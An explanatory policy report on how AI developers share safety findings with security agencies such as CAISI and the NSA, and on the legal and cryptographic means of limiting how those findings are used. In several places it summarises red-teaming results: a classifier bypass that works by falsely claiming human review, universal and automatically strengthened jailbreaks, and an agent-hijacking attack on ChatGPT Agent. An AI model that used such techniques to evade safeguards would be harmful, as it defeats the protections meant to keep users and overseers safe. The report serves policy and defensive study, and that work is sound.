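# Information barriers and purpose limits for AI safety findings shared with security agencies

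## What AI developers give security agencies and what limits they can ask for

Information barriers and purpose limits are rules about who may see information and what they may do with it. They matter in AI safety because the companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, let government bodies test those models, often before release. The testers get scores, attack methods, details of software flaws and sometimes continuing access to the model. Some testers work alongside agencies that spy on foreign networks and break into them. Until every customer has the repair, a flaw that a tester reports to a manufacturer can also be used to break into customers' systems.

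A *finding* is anything someone learns by testing an AI model, whether a conclusion, a measurement, a method or a specific flaw. An *evaluator* is a person or organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities or weaknesses.

### The government bodies

In the United States, AI developers' main contact is a civilian agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is part of the Commerce Department, develops technical standards and measurement methods, and has no espionage role. Its AI testing unit began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) gives its new name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Under the mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards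 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the unit leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. It also coordinates with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies on evaluations, so its civilian status does not by itself keep findings away from them.

The National Security Agency (NSA) protects the computer systems that the US government uses for national security and spies on foreign communications. US Cyber Command is the military command that defends Pentagon networks and attacks foreign ones. General Paul Nakasone headed both in 2023, according to the NSA's news page. An *operational unit* is a part of a military or intelligence agency that collects intelligence or attacks foreign networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, does not spy; it helps civilian agencies and the operators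 of hospitals, banks and utilities defend themselves. A 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information is also abbreviated CISA.

Britain has a similar pair of agencies: the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government evaluator in the science and technology ministry, and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency equivalent to the NSA. In *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, UK AISI describes its purpose as helping governments understand AI's risks and helping developers secure their systems. The two sides are in contact. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA's British counterparts had said they could use Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, through UK AISI.

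### How a pre-release test proceeds

Developers normally give government bodies access to models for evaluation under a testing agreement, which is a contract or memorandum of understanding. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first American agreements in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes access to major new models before and after public release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

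Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opened a second route in June 2026, which is voluntary like the first. A developer may ask the government whether a model's hacking ability makes it a "covered frontier model". If the NSA's director decides it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model.

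Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) lists several forms of access: a service that the company controls, a version running inside a government environment, and access for testing the security of classified networks. A company can switch off its own service far more easily than it can recall a copy running in a government environment.

Developers often remove the model's safeguards for the test. A tester who saw only refusals would learn something about the safeguards but very little about what the model could do for someone who bypassed them. Training teaches the model to decline certain requests, and separate programs called classifiers add another layer by scanning traffic and blocking what looks dangerous. Neither layer removes the model's underlying abilities. Anthropic, for example, offers one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general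 use, and Claude Mythos 5.1 is for vetted customers and has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity.

Testing the safeguards themselves requires developers to share even more. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving testers model versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so that they could build an attack on the unprotected model and then refine it against each defence. The testers also received the design of the safeguards, a record of known weaknesses and live scores from the classifiers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that, for UK AISI, the company turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts and opened up the written reasoning of its internal monitoring models. Real attackers have none of this access, so government testers can reach failures that outsiders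 would struggle to find. Developers invite them for this reason, but it also makes the testers' notes sensitive.

The test may be a set of exam questions, a search for prompts that defeat the safeguards, or an exercise in a simulated network. In one UK AISI exercise that OpenAI described, the model had to find a path into such a network and retrieve a "flag", a hidden item that proves it got in.

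Developers usually get test results quickly. OpenAI and UK AISI met about once a week in the summer of 2025 for repeated rounds of fixes and retests. In the US, evaluators from government agencies other than CAISI may also take part. They give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from across government that CAISI convenes. The agreements also support testing in classified environments.

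The public sees much less. Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) responded to press reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings. If there was such an order, it did not stop all publication, since CAISI has since listed an assessment of a Chinese model that came out a week after those reports. Budd also read the executive order as letting the NSA's director decide when developers and researchers may see the government's cyber assessments. The executive order's wording is ambiguous, and may let the director decide only which models count as covered. The detailed framework under the order would presumably settle the point. The White House finished that framework in August but had still not released it when Conner wrote about it in October in *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

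### Five kinds of material

The government receives five kinds of material through these tests, and some would help an attacker much more than others.

A *conclusion* is a statement that a model can or cannot do something, such as the decision that a model counts as a covered frontier model. An operational unit can learn little from it beyond which model is worth having.

*Measurements* support the conclusion with numbers. Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models, worked with CAISI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop reported that Scale ran roughly 30 models on it, which generally got about half the questions right, and that the best got about 67%. Scores like these help an attacker choose a tool. The test itself is more useful than the scores because anyone who has it can use it to improve a model, and Scale keeps the data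 private. Hacking scores are also harder to interpret. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from GAO, the auditors who work for Congress, found no widely accepted criteria for assessing what generative AI can do in attack or defence.

*Methods* have much higher offensive value. Some are for elicitation, which draws out the full ability of a model that would otherwise underperform, and others attack a model's safeguards. Government testers found they could bypass Anthropic's classifiers by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the content. They also built a "universal jailbreak", a technique that defeats safeguards across many requests instead of one, and an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into a strong one. A method can keep working after a developer fixes any single vulnerability. Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak because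 patching only that exploit would have left them vulnerable to others of the same class.

A *specific software flaw* is the most directly usable item, but it also loses its value the fastest. CAISI found two in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. The testers first thought that neither could be exploited, but when they combined the flaws with a trick for hijacking the AI agent, the attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems that the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, and the finding lost its offensive value. OpenAI could act that quickly because it runs the product on its own machines. A flaw in equipment installed in thousands of offices remains usable until the last owner updates.

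*Access to the model itself* is the most general of the five, since whoever has the model can produce new conclusions, measurements, methods and flaws without the original tester's help. If the safeguards are off, the main obstacle to using it for attack is also gone. How long access stays useful depends on its form. Parts of the NSA, for example, temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 in 2026 during an export control dispute between Anthropic and the administration.

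Suppose a CAISI tester is examining an unreleased model with its safeguards off. She learns that the model can find a class of network equipment flaws that let a malformed message skip the login check, but only when it is first prompted to write out the rules every message should follow.

| Kind of material | In the invented case | What an operational unit gains |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | "This model can find login flaws in common routers." | A reason to seek access to the model |
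| Measurement | It found such flaws in 14 of 20 routers, in about three hours each. | An estimate of cost, and a hint of how common the flaws are |
| Method | The wording and order of the prompt | A search it can repeat on equipment the tester never examined, given a capable model |
| Specific flaw | One router, one software version, and the message that skips its login | Entry to that router wherever the owner has not updated |
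| Access | The model, without safeguards, for 30 days | Its own searches, on targets of its own choosing |

Defenders need much of the same material. The router's manufacturer cannot repair the login check without knowing the specific flaw, and the developer needs the method to make its safeguards recognise the prompt. An official deciding whether to ask the developer to delay the release probably needs only the conclusion and the measurement. How much a recipient needs therefore depends on the job, and most of the limits a developer might propose are based on that difference.

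### Limits and the uses they try to prevent

A *purpose limit* is a rule that the recipient of information may use it only for the purpose for which it was given. The tester's report might come with the condition that the government use it only to get routers repaired. An *information barrier* keeps information held by one group from reaching another group in the same organisation or government. With a barrier, the report might stay with CAISI and CISA and never enter an NSA system.

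Both aim to prevent *secondary use*, which is using information for a purpose other than the one it was given for. An operational unit would make secondary use of the report if it used the router flaw described there to break into a foreign ministry's network. *Derivative use* is subtler, and means using what one learned from protected information to obtain something new, without using the information itself. An NSA analyst who reads the report and a month later suggests that colleagues look for skipped login checks in another maker's routers has made derivative use of it.

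### What each side fears

Developers and safety researchers worry that work they did to make systems safer will be used in an attack. Official descriptions of the testing give this worry some basis. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the review window under the executive order gives agencies time to test models for offensive as well as defensive uses. It adds that companies may face more probing questions about model design, training data and their own attack tests, and that gathering these details in federal systems could attract thieves. The NSA is reportedly already trying Mythos for both offense and defense.

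Testing is voluntary, so a company that distrusts where its information will end up can share less. It can provide a model with its safeguards left on instead of removed, or withhold design documents. Safety would suffer, because Anthropic and OpenAI both credit deep access for the quality of what the testers found. It is hard to tell from outside whether any company has held back for this reason. The number of developers with CAISI agreements rose from two to five in the spring of 2026, soon after Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the department's demand to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes". The increase is evidence against a general withdrawal from testing, but signing an agreement doesn't show how much a company shares under it.

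Security officials worry about a different danger, which is learning of new AI abilities too late. GAO describes a low-skilled attacker who used several commercial AI services in February 2026 to mount a widespread attack with stolen passwords. If a government first learns of a new hacking ability on the day of public release, it learns of it at the same time as everyone else. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, has said that the agency wants access to "all the models". Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, made the point more bluntly in Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026), and he was thinking of hacking tools as well as defences.

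The NSA also has useful expertise, because people who break into networks for a living know which weaknesses matter. Budd wants CAISI to keep publishing, but also wants the NSA to work with it. Offensive use is not improper in itself, since collecting foreign intelligence is part of the NSA's lawful mission, and Kosiba says that people will check that the agency's use of AI complies with surveillance law. On this view, a strict purpose limit would leave an officer knowing of a weakness in an adversary's network but unable to act on it, while the adversary, who might find the same weakness in American equipment, would have no such limit.

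Developers and researchers who still want limits could ask for the protections below, listed roughly in the order they would apply as a finding moves toward an operational unit.

- Sharing less, for instance the conclusion without the method.
- Use clauses in agreements and contracts. One planned government contract would keep an AI model off Americans' data, according to officials whom The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cited.
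- Civilian evaluators, who receive the material in place of a security agency.
- Staff separation between defenders and operational units inside one agency.
- Disclosure reviews, in which officials decide whether to report a flaw to the manufacturer or keep it for their own use.
- Statutory limits on what agencies may do with information that companies give them.
- Outside oversight by inspectors general and Congress.
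- Public reporting by agencies and companies.

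## Why limits on knowledge are harder to enforce than limits on data

Nearly all of these protections assume that somebody can find out when a recipient has broken a limit, which is realistic for data. Suppose CAISI shares the invented CAISI tester's report on the router on the condition that the government uses it only for repairs. CAISI tags the file with its origin and permitted purpose. The receiving agency's computers open it only for accounts on the repair team and log each time someone reads, searches or copies it. Once the manufacturer's fix is out, an administrator deletes the file. An auditor then compares the log with the list of people who had permission, and asks anyone in the log who isn't on the list to explain.

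People can get around every one of these steps. An employee can photograph a screen or retype the report into an untagged file, and old backups often remain after a file is deleted. But an auditor can search for stray copies and may find them.

An analyst on the repair team who reads the report also learns its trick of making the model write out the rules for a message before looking for flaws. Nobody can tag that idea, lock her out of it or delete it from her memory. If she uses it three months later on another maker's routers, the log still contains only her one authorised reading. She can say she thought of it herself. That may be true, since researchers sometimes find the same weakness independently, and she may not be sure whether it is.

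### How criminal law handles derivative use

American courts have dealt with a version of this problem since the nineteenth century. The Fifth Amendment lets people refuse to give testimony that would incriminate them, but Congress allows prosecutors and congressional committees to compel that testimony in exchange for immunity. An 1868 law barred prosecutors from using the testimony itself. In 1892 the Supreme Court found this protection inadequate because prosecutors could still use the testimony to find other evidence. Congress then gave witnesses full immunity from prosecution over whatever they described. This let some criminals avoid punishment, but it was easy to enforce because a judge only had to check whether a new charge concerned the same events.

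In 1970 Congress returned to a narrower form of immunity. The government could prosecute the witness, but it could not use the testimony or anything "directly or indirectly derived" from it. The Supreme Court upheld this law in *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), rejecting a challenge from witnesses who had refused to answer a California grand jury's questions. They argued that nobody would be able to detect the subtle ways their testimony might help a prosecutor. In response, the majority held that once a defendant shows he testified under immunity, prosecutors must prove that their evidence comes from a "legitimate source wholly independent of the compelled testimony".

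Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented, writing that only the prosecutors can trace how one piece of information led to another, so a witness who suspects misuse will struggle to show it. He also thought good faith was not enough, because an honest prosecutor cannot know what each of several hundred employees did with the testimony. Both objections apply more strongly to an intelligence agency, which is larger than a prosecutor's office and keeps more secrets.

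Oliver North's case was a hard test of the rule. North was a White House aide at the centre of the Iran-Contra affair, in which officials secretly sold arms to Iran and sent some of the proceeds to Nicaraguan rebels. Congress compelled him to testify for six days in July 1987, live on national television. Lawrence Walsh, the independent counsel investigating the same events, had warned Congress that immunity could wreck a prosecution. Before the hearings, his office recorded what potential witnesses knew, a practice lawyers call "canning". His staff also avoided the broadcasts and kept a file of their accidental exposures to them.

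The shielding worked, but it kept Walsh's team unaware of evidence that was already public. North's superior, John Poindexter, told Congress in open hearings that he had destroyed a presidential order authorising an arms shipment. According to the Office of Independent Counsel's *United States v. Oliver L. North*, Walsh's team first learned of the destruction when North described it at his own trial in 1989, after two and a half years of investigation.

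The jury convicted North on three of twelve counts. In *United States of America v. Oliver L. North* (1990), a divided D.C. Circuit appeals court set the convictions aside. It accepted that the prosecutors had not used North's compelled testimony, but was concerned that many of the witnesses had watched or studied it. One CIA lawyer had taped most of it and annotated the transcripts. Robert McFarlane, a former national security adviser, had testified to Congress before North did, then asked to come back afterwards and changed his account. The trial judge had told witnesses to say only what they personally knew, but the appeals court doubted that this was enough to keep North's testimony from influencing their answers. It ordered a hearing to review the evidence witness by witness and, if necessary, line by line.

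Walsh asked the court to reconsider. In *United States v. L North* (1990), the judges replied that keeping prosecutors away from testimony does not prove that nobody used it. They added that if a witness could not tell how far North's testimony had affected him, that uncertainty would count against the prosecution. At the new hearing, McFarlane said that North's testimony had "colored" what he told the jury, and Walsh agreed to dismiss the case in September 1991. In *US v. Poindexter* (1992), the D.C. Circuit overturned Poindexter's five convictions because Walsh had failed to show that Poindexter's compelled testimony went unused.

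So courts can police derivative use, but doing so may make some prosecutions impractical. Chief Judge Patricia Wald, who dissented in North's case, thought the majority had made it "virtually impossible" to try anyone who had testified to Congress under immunity. Even ordinary tracing takes a lot of work. When prosecutors charged private security guards over a shooting in Iraq, the judge spent three weeks and heard 25 witnesses to establish where the guards' compelled statements had gone. The judge found that exposure to those statements had tainted the testimony of guards and Iraqi witnesses, a guard's journal and physical evidence. The D.C. Circuit (2011) sent the case back because the judge had thrown out whole blocks of evidence when only parts might have been tainted.

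Courts still disagree about whether prosecutors may use immunized testimony in ways that produce no evidence, such as deciding whom to charge or planning a cross-examination. In one case a prosecutor had read three volumes of a man's testimony without knowing that it was immunized. An appeals court concluded that he could not have wiped it from his mind, and forbade all use by prosecutors, including these uses. Other appeals courts thought that this went too far, because any exposure to the testimony would then amount to full immunity. An operational unit could benefit from an AI safety finding in the same way. If it learns that a class of router is weak and moves its own researchers onto that class, the finding has directed their work, even though the result may contain nothing from the report.

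### What a developer would have in place of a trial

North could enforce the limit because a court had power over his convictions, he had a personal right to complain, and the government carried the burden of proof. It also helped that prosecutors have to present their evidence in front of the defendant, which exposes the suspected use. An AI developer trying to enforce a similar limit would have far fewer of these advantages.

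Getting into court is the first difficulty. The federal trade secret statute lets companies sue over stolen secrets, but it creates no private right to sue over "otherwise lawful activity" by a US government body. Foreign intelligence collection is lawful in itself, so a developer who thought the NSA had used its jailbreak method abroad would probably fail under that statute. A lawsuit over a broken testing agreement might do better, depending on what the agreement promised, but secrecy could still defeat it. Even in North's case, Walsh had to drop the central conspiracy charge because the Reagan administration would not declassify material that the defence was entitled to use.

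A developer would also have trouble finding out that its findings had been misused. North knew that he was on trial, but a company gets no comparable notice when an agency breaks into a foreign ministry. The ministry, which suffers the direct harm, is unlikely to know how the attackers got in. If the company did become suspicious, it would normally bear the burden of proving misuse, and the agency would hold the records it needed. Marshall feared that witnesses would be in this position. The remedy would also be weaker than excluding tainted evidence from a trial, because a judge cannot undo an intrusion.

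Developers could try to write the burden of proof into a contract. An agency might agree that, before it receives a report, it will seal a dated list of the router flaws it already knows. If a dispute arose, a cleared inspector could open the list and check whether the agency knew of the flaw first. This would protect an honest agency as much as the developer. But foreign spies would want to steal the list, and it could not help prove that the agency's staff came up with an idea independently after reading the report.

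### Clean rooms and barred jobs

Companies have long faced the same difficulty with each other's secrets, and they often respond by controlling who learns what. In clean-room software development, one team studies an existing program and writes a description of what it does. A separate team then writes a new program using only that description. If the original's owner alleges copying, the company can show that the programmers never saw the original code.

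A dispute in March 2026 concerned a software rewrite made without that separation. The maintainers of chardet, a widely used tool for detecting how a text file encodes its characters, released a completely rewritten version under a more permissive licence. LWN, a news site for open-source developers, reported that they had used Anthropic's Claude to write it. Chardet's creator, Mark Pilgrim, objected that the maintainers had "ample exposure" to the old code. Richard Fontana, who co-wrote a version of the original licence, disagreed in a comment quoted by Willison (2026). He saw no basis for a violation because nobody had identified copyrightable material from the old versions in the new one.

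Pilgrim's objection is about what the maintainers had seen, and Fontana's reply is about what they produced. Anyone can check Fontana's point by comparing the two chardet programs. A developer cannot compare its finding with a classified operation, so it has to rely on controlling who sees the finding. Copyright is also an imperfect model because it protects how a program is written but not its underlying ideas, and a developer that shares an attack method is worried mainly about the idea.

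Trade secret law sometimes covers ideas in people's heads. Under the "inevitable disclosure" doctrine, a company can win a trade secret claim by showing that a former employee's new job will inevitably lead him to rely on its secrets (Shoemaker 2025). The best-known case is *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995; reproduced in full by WIPO). William Redmond ran PepsiCo's California business and knew its pricing and marketing plans for the coming year. Quaker, which made the rival sports drink Gatorade, hired him. Redmond had signed confidentiality agreements with both companies and offered to consult Quaker's lawyers whenever a decision might involve what he knew.

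The trial judge was not persuaded. Redmond would have needed an "uncanny ability to compartmentalize information", and the only practical check on him would have been his own word, which the judge did not trust because Redmond had misled PepsiCo about the job offer. The court kept him out of the new job for about five months and permanently barred him from using or disclosing PepsiCo's secrets. An appeals court upheld both orders. It cited an earlier ruling about an employee who, even with "the best of good faith", would struggle to keep a former employer's manufacturing techniques out of his new work. A company also does not have to wait for a leak before seeking an injunction. In a case that Halligan (2026) describes, B. F. Goodrich won one against a former employee although the court had no evidence that he had disclosed any secret.

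Other courts dislike the doctrine because it punishes people for what they know. Written Description (2019), a law blog, quotes a California court's complaint that the doctrine leads to an order "prohibiting employment, not just use of trade secrets". Holland & Knight (2023), a law firm, found the states divided on the doctrine. Federal law protects workers more. Under *18 U.S.C. § 1836. Civil proceedings*, a judge may not stop someone from taking a job, and may set conditions on it only with evidence of threatened misuse, not merely because of "the information the person knows".

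For AI testing, the equivalent would be a waiting period before a tester could join an operational unit. This would be easy to check, because employers keep records of who works where. But it would restrict the careers of people who had done nothing wrong, and some good testers might refuse the work.

### Two illustrations with assumed numbers

Suppose an operational unit would gain G from secondary use, would face a penalty L if caught, and has a probability p of being caught. If the unit weighs nothing else, the limit deters it only when pL > G. Assume, for illustration, that G is 10 and L is 100. If access logs expose half of all misuse of a file, the expected penalty is 50, which is enough to deter the unit. To catch misuse of a remembered idea, an investigator has to notice the use and then rule out independent discovery. If each step succeeds one time in ten, p is 1% and the expected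 penalty is 1, so L would have to exceed 1,000 to deter the unit.

Many officials follow rules without making such a calculation, so the condition underestimates their compliance. But it overestimates how well penalties work on people like McFarlane, whose memory shifted after he heard someone else's account, because a penalty cannot deter a use that the person does not notice.

Staff turnover can defeat a limit even when everyone means well, because a barrier between two offices does little about what people remember when they move from one to the other. As a hypothetical example, if a civilian evaluator had 20 testers, each with an independent 10% chance of moving to an operational unit in any year, the chance that at least one would move within a year would be about 88% (1 − 0.9^20). If a waiting period cut each tester's chance to 1%, that figure would fall to about 18%. Moving is not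 misuse, and a tester who moves may know nothing useful.

### Which findings a limit can still protect

Much of what developers share is easier to control than an idea. Nobody can memorise a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, and few people could reproduce a long jailbreak prompt or working exploit code from memory. These are data, and tags, logs and deletion work on them about as well as on any other file. Some knowledge also stops being useful, as knowledge of the ChatGPT Agent flaws did once OpenAI had fixed them. An analyst who remembers how to make a model search for flaws still needs a capable model. If that model runs on the developer's servers, the developer may see her attempt in its logs.

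The five kinds of material therefore need different treatment. A conclusion is easy to remember and repeat, so a purpose limit on it is nearly unenforceable, though a breach usually does little harm. The same is true of measurements, but the test that produced them is data and can be withheld. An official may remember that a model answered two-thirds of the chemistry questions correctly, but not the 600 questions themselves, which the evaluator can keep on its own machines.

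Limits are hardest to enforce on methods. A developer can control the exact prompt, but the idea behind it may fit in a sentence and stay useful for years. The developer has few ways to detect misuse after sharing the idea, so it should decide who needs the method beforehand.

When a finding concerns a specific flaw, fixing the flaw quickly does more good than policing how analysts use what they know. An analyst may well remember which router skips its login check, but that knowledge becomes less useful as owners install the update. A rule that the report must reach the manufacturer within days would protect customers even if somebody ignored the purpose limit.

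Access to the model is the easiest of the five to control if the developer hosts it. The developer can log every request, set limits on use and switch the service off. If the model runs inside a government environment, the agency probably holds the logs, and the developer has to trust whoever reads them. Users also keep everything they learned from the model after it is switched off, including any flaws they have not reported.

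## Sharing conclusions about AI risks without attack methods

An analyst cannot misuse an attack method she never received, so sharing less protects a developer even if the recipient breaks its promises. But the developer then has to guess what the recipient needs, and may guess wrong.

### How tiered disclosure works

In tiered disclosure, the sender splits a finding into parts, ranks them by how much they would help an attacker, and gives each recipient only the parts its job requires. The hypothetical CAISI tester, who learned that an unreleased model could find login flaws in routers, would write several documents instead of one report. She would then send each recipient the least sensitive documents that let it make its decisions or repairs.

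| Document | Who gets it | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion: the model can find login flaws in common routers | Officials deciding whether to ask for a delay, CISA, the NSA, allied governments | Recipients may pass it on within government |
| Measurement: 14 of 20 routers, about three hours each, no brands named | CISA staff planning for a wave of repairs, officials comparing models | No forwarding without CAISI's consent |
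| Method: the prompt | The developer's safeguards team, two or three testers who repeat the result | Named readers, on a system that logs each reading |
| Specific flaws: one file per router | The manufacturer of that router | A deadline for the repair, after which CAISI deletes its working copies |

A recipient that wants more detail has to explain in writing how it would use it, and CAISI records the request and the answer. CAISI can also relax the terms over time, because other researchers can learn from the flaw at little risk once most owners have installed a fix.

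Careless wording can still turn the measurement into a list of targets, for example by naming the 14 routers. An agency could also assemble the same list by asking about one brand at a time, even if each answer looked harmless.

The NSA is the hardest recipient to assign to a tier. If one of the 14 routers is in a Pentagon network, the agency's defenders have a good reason to want that file before the manufacturer has a fix. Tiering by job would give it to them, and the developer would then depend on whatever separates those defenders from the agency's operational units.

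### Publishing scores but not attacks

Government evaluators already publish conclusions and measurements about AI models' hacking ability while leaving out the attacks. One example is the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, published on July 23, 2026. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, had released Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish its weights by July 27, after which anyone could run the model and nobody could recall it.

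One of the two tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and measures how far the model gets in turning each one into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, previously the best at hacking among models with downloadable weights, scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the most capable models reached it in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

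The other test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models completed it in six and seven.

The institutes acknowledged the limits of these tests. They estimated Kimi K3's overall ability from ExploitBench alone, and the simulated network had no defenders and a planted route for the attacker. They also switched off the American models' safeguards, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. They concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access.

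A bank or a ministry can plan on that basis without seeing any prompts or attack code, and the published assessment contains neither. A criminal choosing a tool can also learn from it that a capable model would soon be free to download and would not refuse. The institutes presumably judged that defenders needed the warning more.

### Checking a result without receiving everything

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to run the test while officials watch, because the model stays where it is and nobody has to build anything. But the officials cannot tell whether the model being tested is the one the developer will release, or whether the developer tried many versions and is showing the most convenient one. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) mentions a leading lab that tested 27 private variants of its models on a public leaderboard and then published the top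 scorer. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a device attached to AI chips that could certify which model a test ran on without revealing the model's details.

Access through a company-controlled service lets officials ask the model their own questions while the weights stay with the company. But the company can read every question and may learn what equipment the agency is worried about. Questions can also leak into training data, so that later models score well because they were trained on the test. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. The company can also refuse access. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reported that Anthropic had declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Finally, the service protects only the model,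 so officials who ask it about routers still receive whatever flaws it finds.

#### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted, so that even the owner of the machine cannot read it. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the software it is running, using a secret key that its manufacturer built in. This lets two organisations that distrust each other run a test together:

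1. Both sides review the software that will run and agree on what it may output.
2. Each checks the signed fingerprint to confirm that the enclave is running that software.
3. The developer sends in the encrypted model, and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions.
4. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed output and shuts down.

Often each side also has code it wants to hide from the other. PySyft, a tool from the nonprofit OpenMined, can let them do this if the hidden parts use only approved functions that cannot send data out.

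OpenMined first tried the idea in 2024 with UK AISI staff and Anthropic. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe using the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset as harmless stand-ins for the secrets. With everyone on a call, agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, including 1 minute and 11 seconds of computing time.

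Tests with real secrets followed in 2026. AVERI, a nonprofit evaluator, tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished questions on subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks, and Singapore's AI safety institute ran its own private set. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the questions nor the answers. The AVERI test used a single NVIDIA H100 chip, and Trask and colleagues put the slowdown from encryption at under 5%. Legal agreements and code review took more effort than computing. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation* lists a grant of $10.9 million over two years to develop the system.

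The 2026 test still required a good deal of trust. Removing all of Google's proprietary code would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted some code that it could not inspect. Using an enclave also means trusting the cloud company and the chip manufacturer not to collude against the user. In this test, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and operated the service that verified the enclave. A security agency would probably want a different company's cloud, as in the 2024 pilot, which ran on Microsoft's. Neither pilot tested the multi-chip setups that the largest models need.

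Google DeepMind's Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) suggest in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the method will matter most for sensitive tests, such as those on cybersecurity or by government bodies. Hiding the questions also has a drawback for a developer worried about secondary use. The developer gives up the logs that might show an agency using a test to search for flaws in real equipment, and has to rely on the rule about outputs instead. AVERI's staff received and graded the model's answers. In the router case, the answers would contain the flaws, so the enclave would have to grade them automatically and release only the score, "14 of 20".

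#### Cryptographic commitments

A commitment lets someone prove later that they had a document and have not changed it. It uses a hash function, which turns any file into a short string that nobody can feasibly turn back into the file. The sender hands over *c* = *H*(*m*, *r*), where *m* is the finding and *r* is a long random number that stops others from testing guesses. When the sender reveals *m* and *r*, anyone can recompute *c* on an ordinary computer in a fraction of a second and check that it matches. Until then, *c* reveals nothing about the finding. A match does not show that the finding is true.

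Commitments become more useful with spot checks. Suppose an official at another agency doubts CAISI's figure of 14 routers. CAISI commits to each of the 14 files separately, the official picks three at random, and CAISI opens those three. If only seven of the files described real flaws, the chance that all three opened files would do so is 7/14 × 6/13 × 5/12, or about 10%. The official would therefore catch the exaggeration about 90% of the time after seeing only three files.

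Commitments would also make an agency's sealed list of already known flaws safer. The developer would hold only the commitment, so foreign spies who stole it would learn nothing about the flaws.

#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the evidence. To apply it to a software flaw, both sides first agree on a program and on what counts as failure, such as writing to memory that the program should not touch. A tool then translates the program into a very large set of equations that has a solution only if some input makes the program fail. A researcher who knows such an input can prove that the equations have a solution without revealing the input.

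DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for much of this work through a programme called SIEVE. The software company Galois alone had a $12.6 million contract (Galois, *Project Fromager*, 2020). DARPA's *Researchers Demonstrate Potential for Zero-Knowledge Proofs in Vulnerability Disclosure* (2021) describes the first results. Galois took about eight minutes to prove that GRIT, a small image converter, contained a known flaw. The security company Trail of Bits proved that it could open a smart lock without showing how. Its proofs took 23 to 256 seconds to check on a desktop computer.

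Later proofs covered larger programs. In *Cheesecloth*, Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues (2023) used a 128-core machine to prove that three programs contained known flaws. Galois' *SIEVE* reports the proof times the company had achieved by the end of the project.

| Program | Time in the 2023 paper | Time by March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GRIT, an image converter | 3 min 40 s | 1 min 33 s |
| FFmpeg, a video tool | 1 h 22 min | 10 min 29 s |
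| OpenSSL, encryption software | 36 h 45 min | 7 h 45 min |

The OpenSSL proof required the two sides to exchange 460 gigabytes of data. It revealed the program and its version, the fact that the program leaked private data, an upper limit on the number of computing steps, and the types of instruction involved. It did not directly show which feature was at fault.

With a proof like this, CAISI could show a sceptical official that a particular router's login check fails, provided both had the router's software. The manufacturer could not repair the router from the proof but would find the report harder to ignore, and DARPA had this use in mind. The SIEVE demonstrations also concerned ordinary programs, and a proof that a router has a flaw does not show that an AI model found it, or how quickly.

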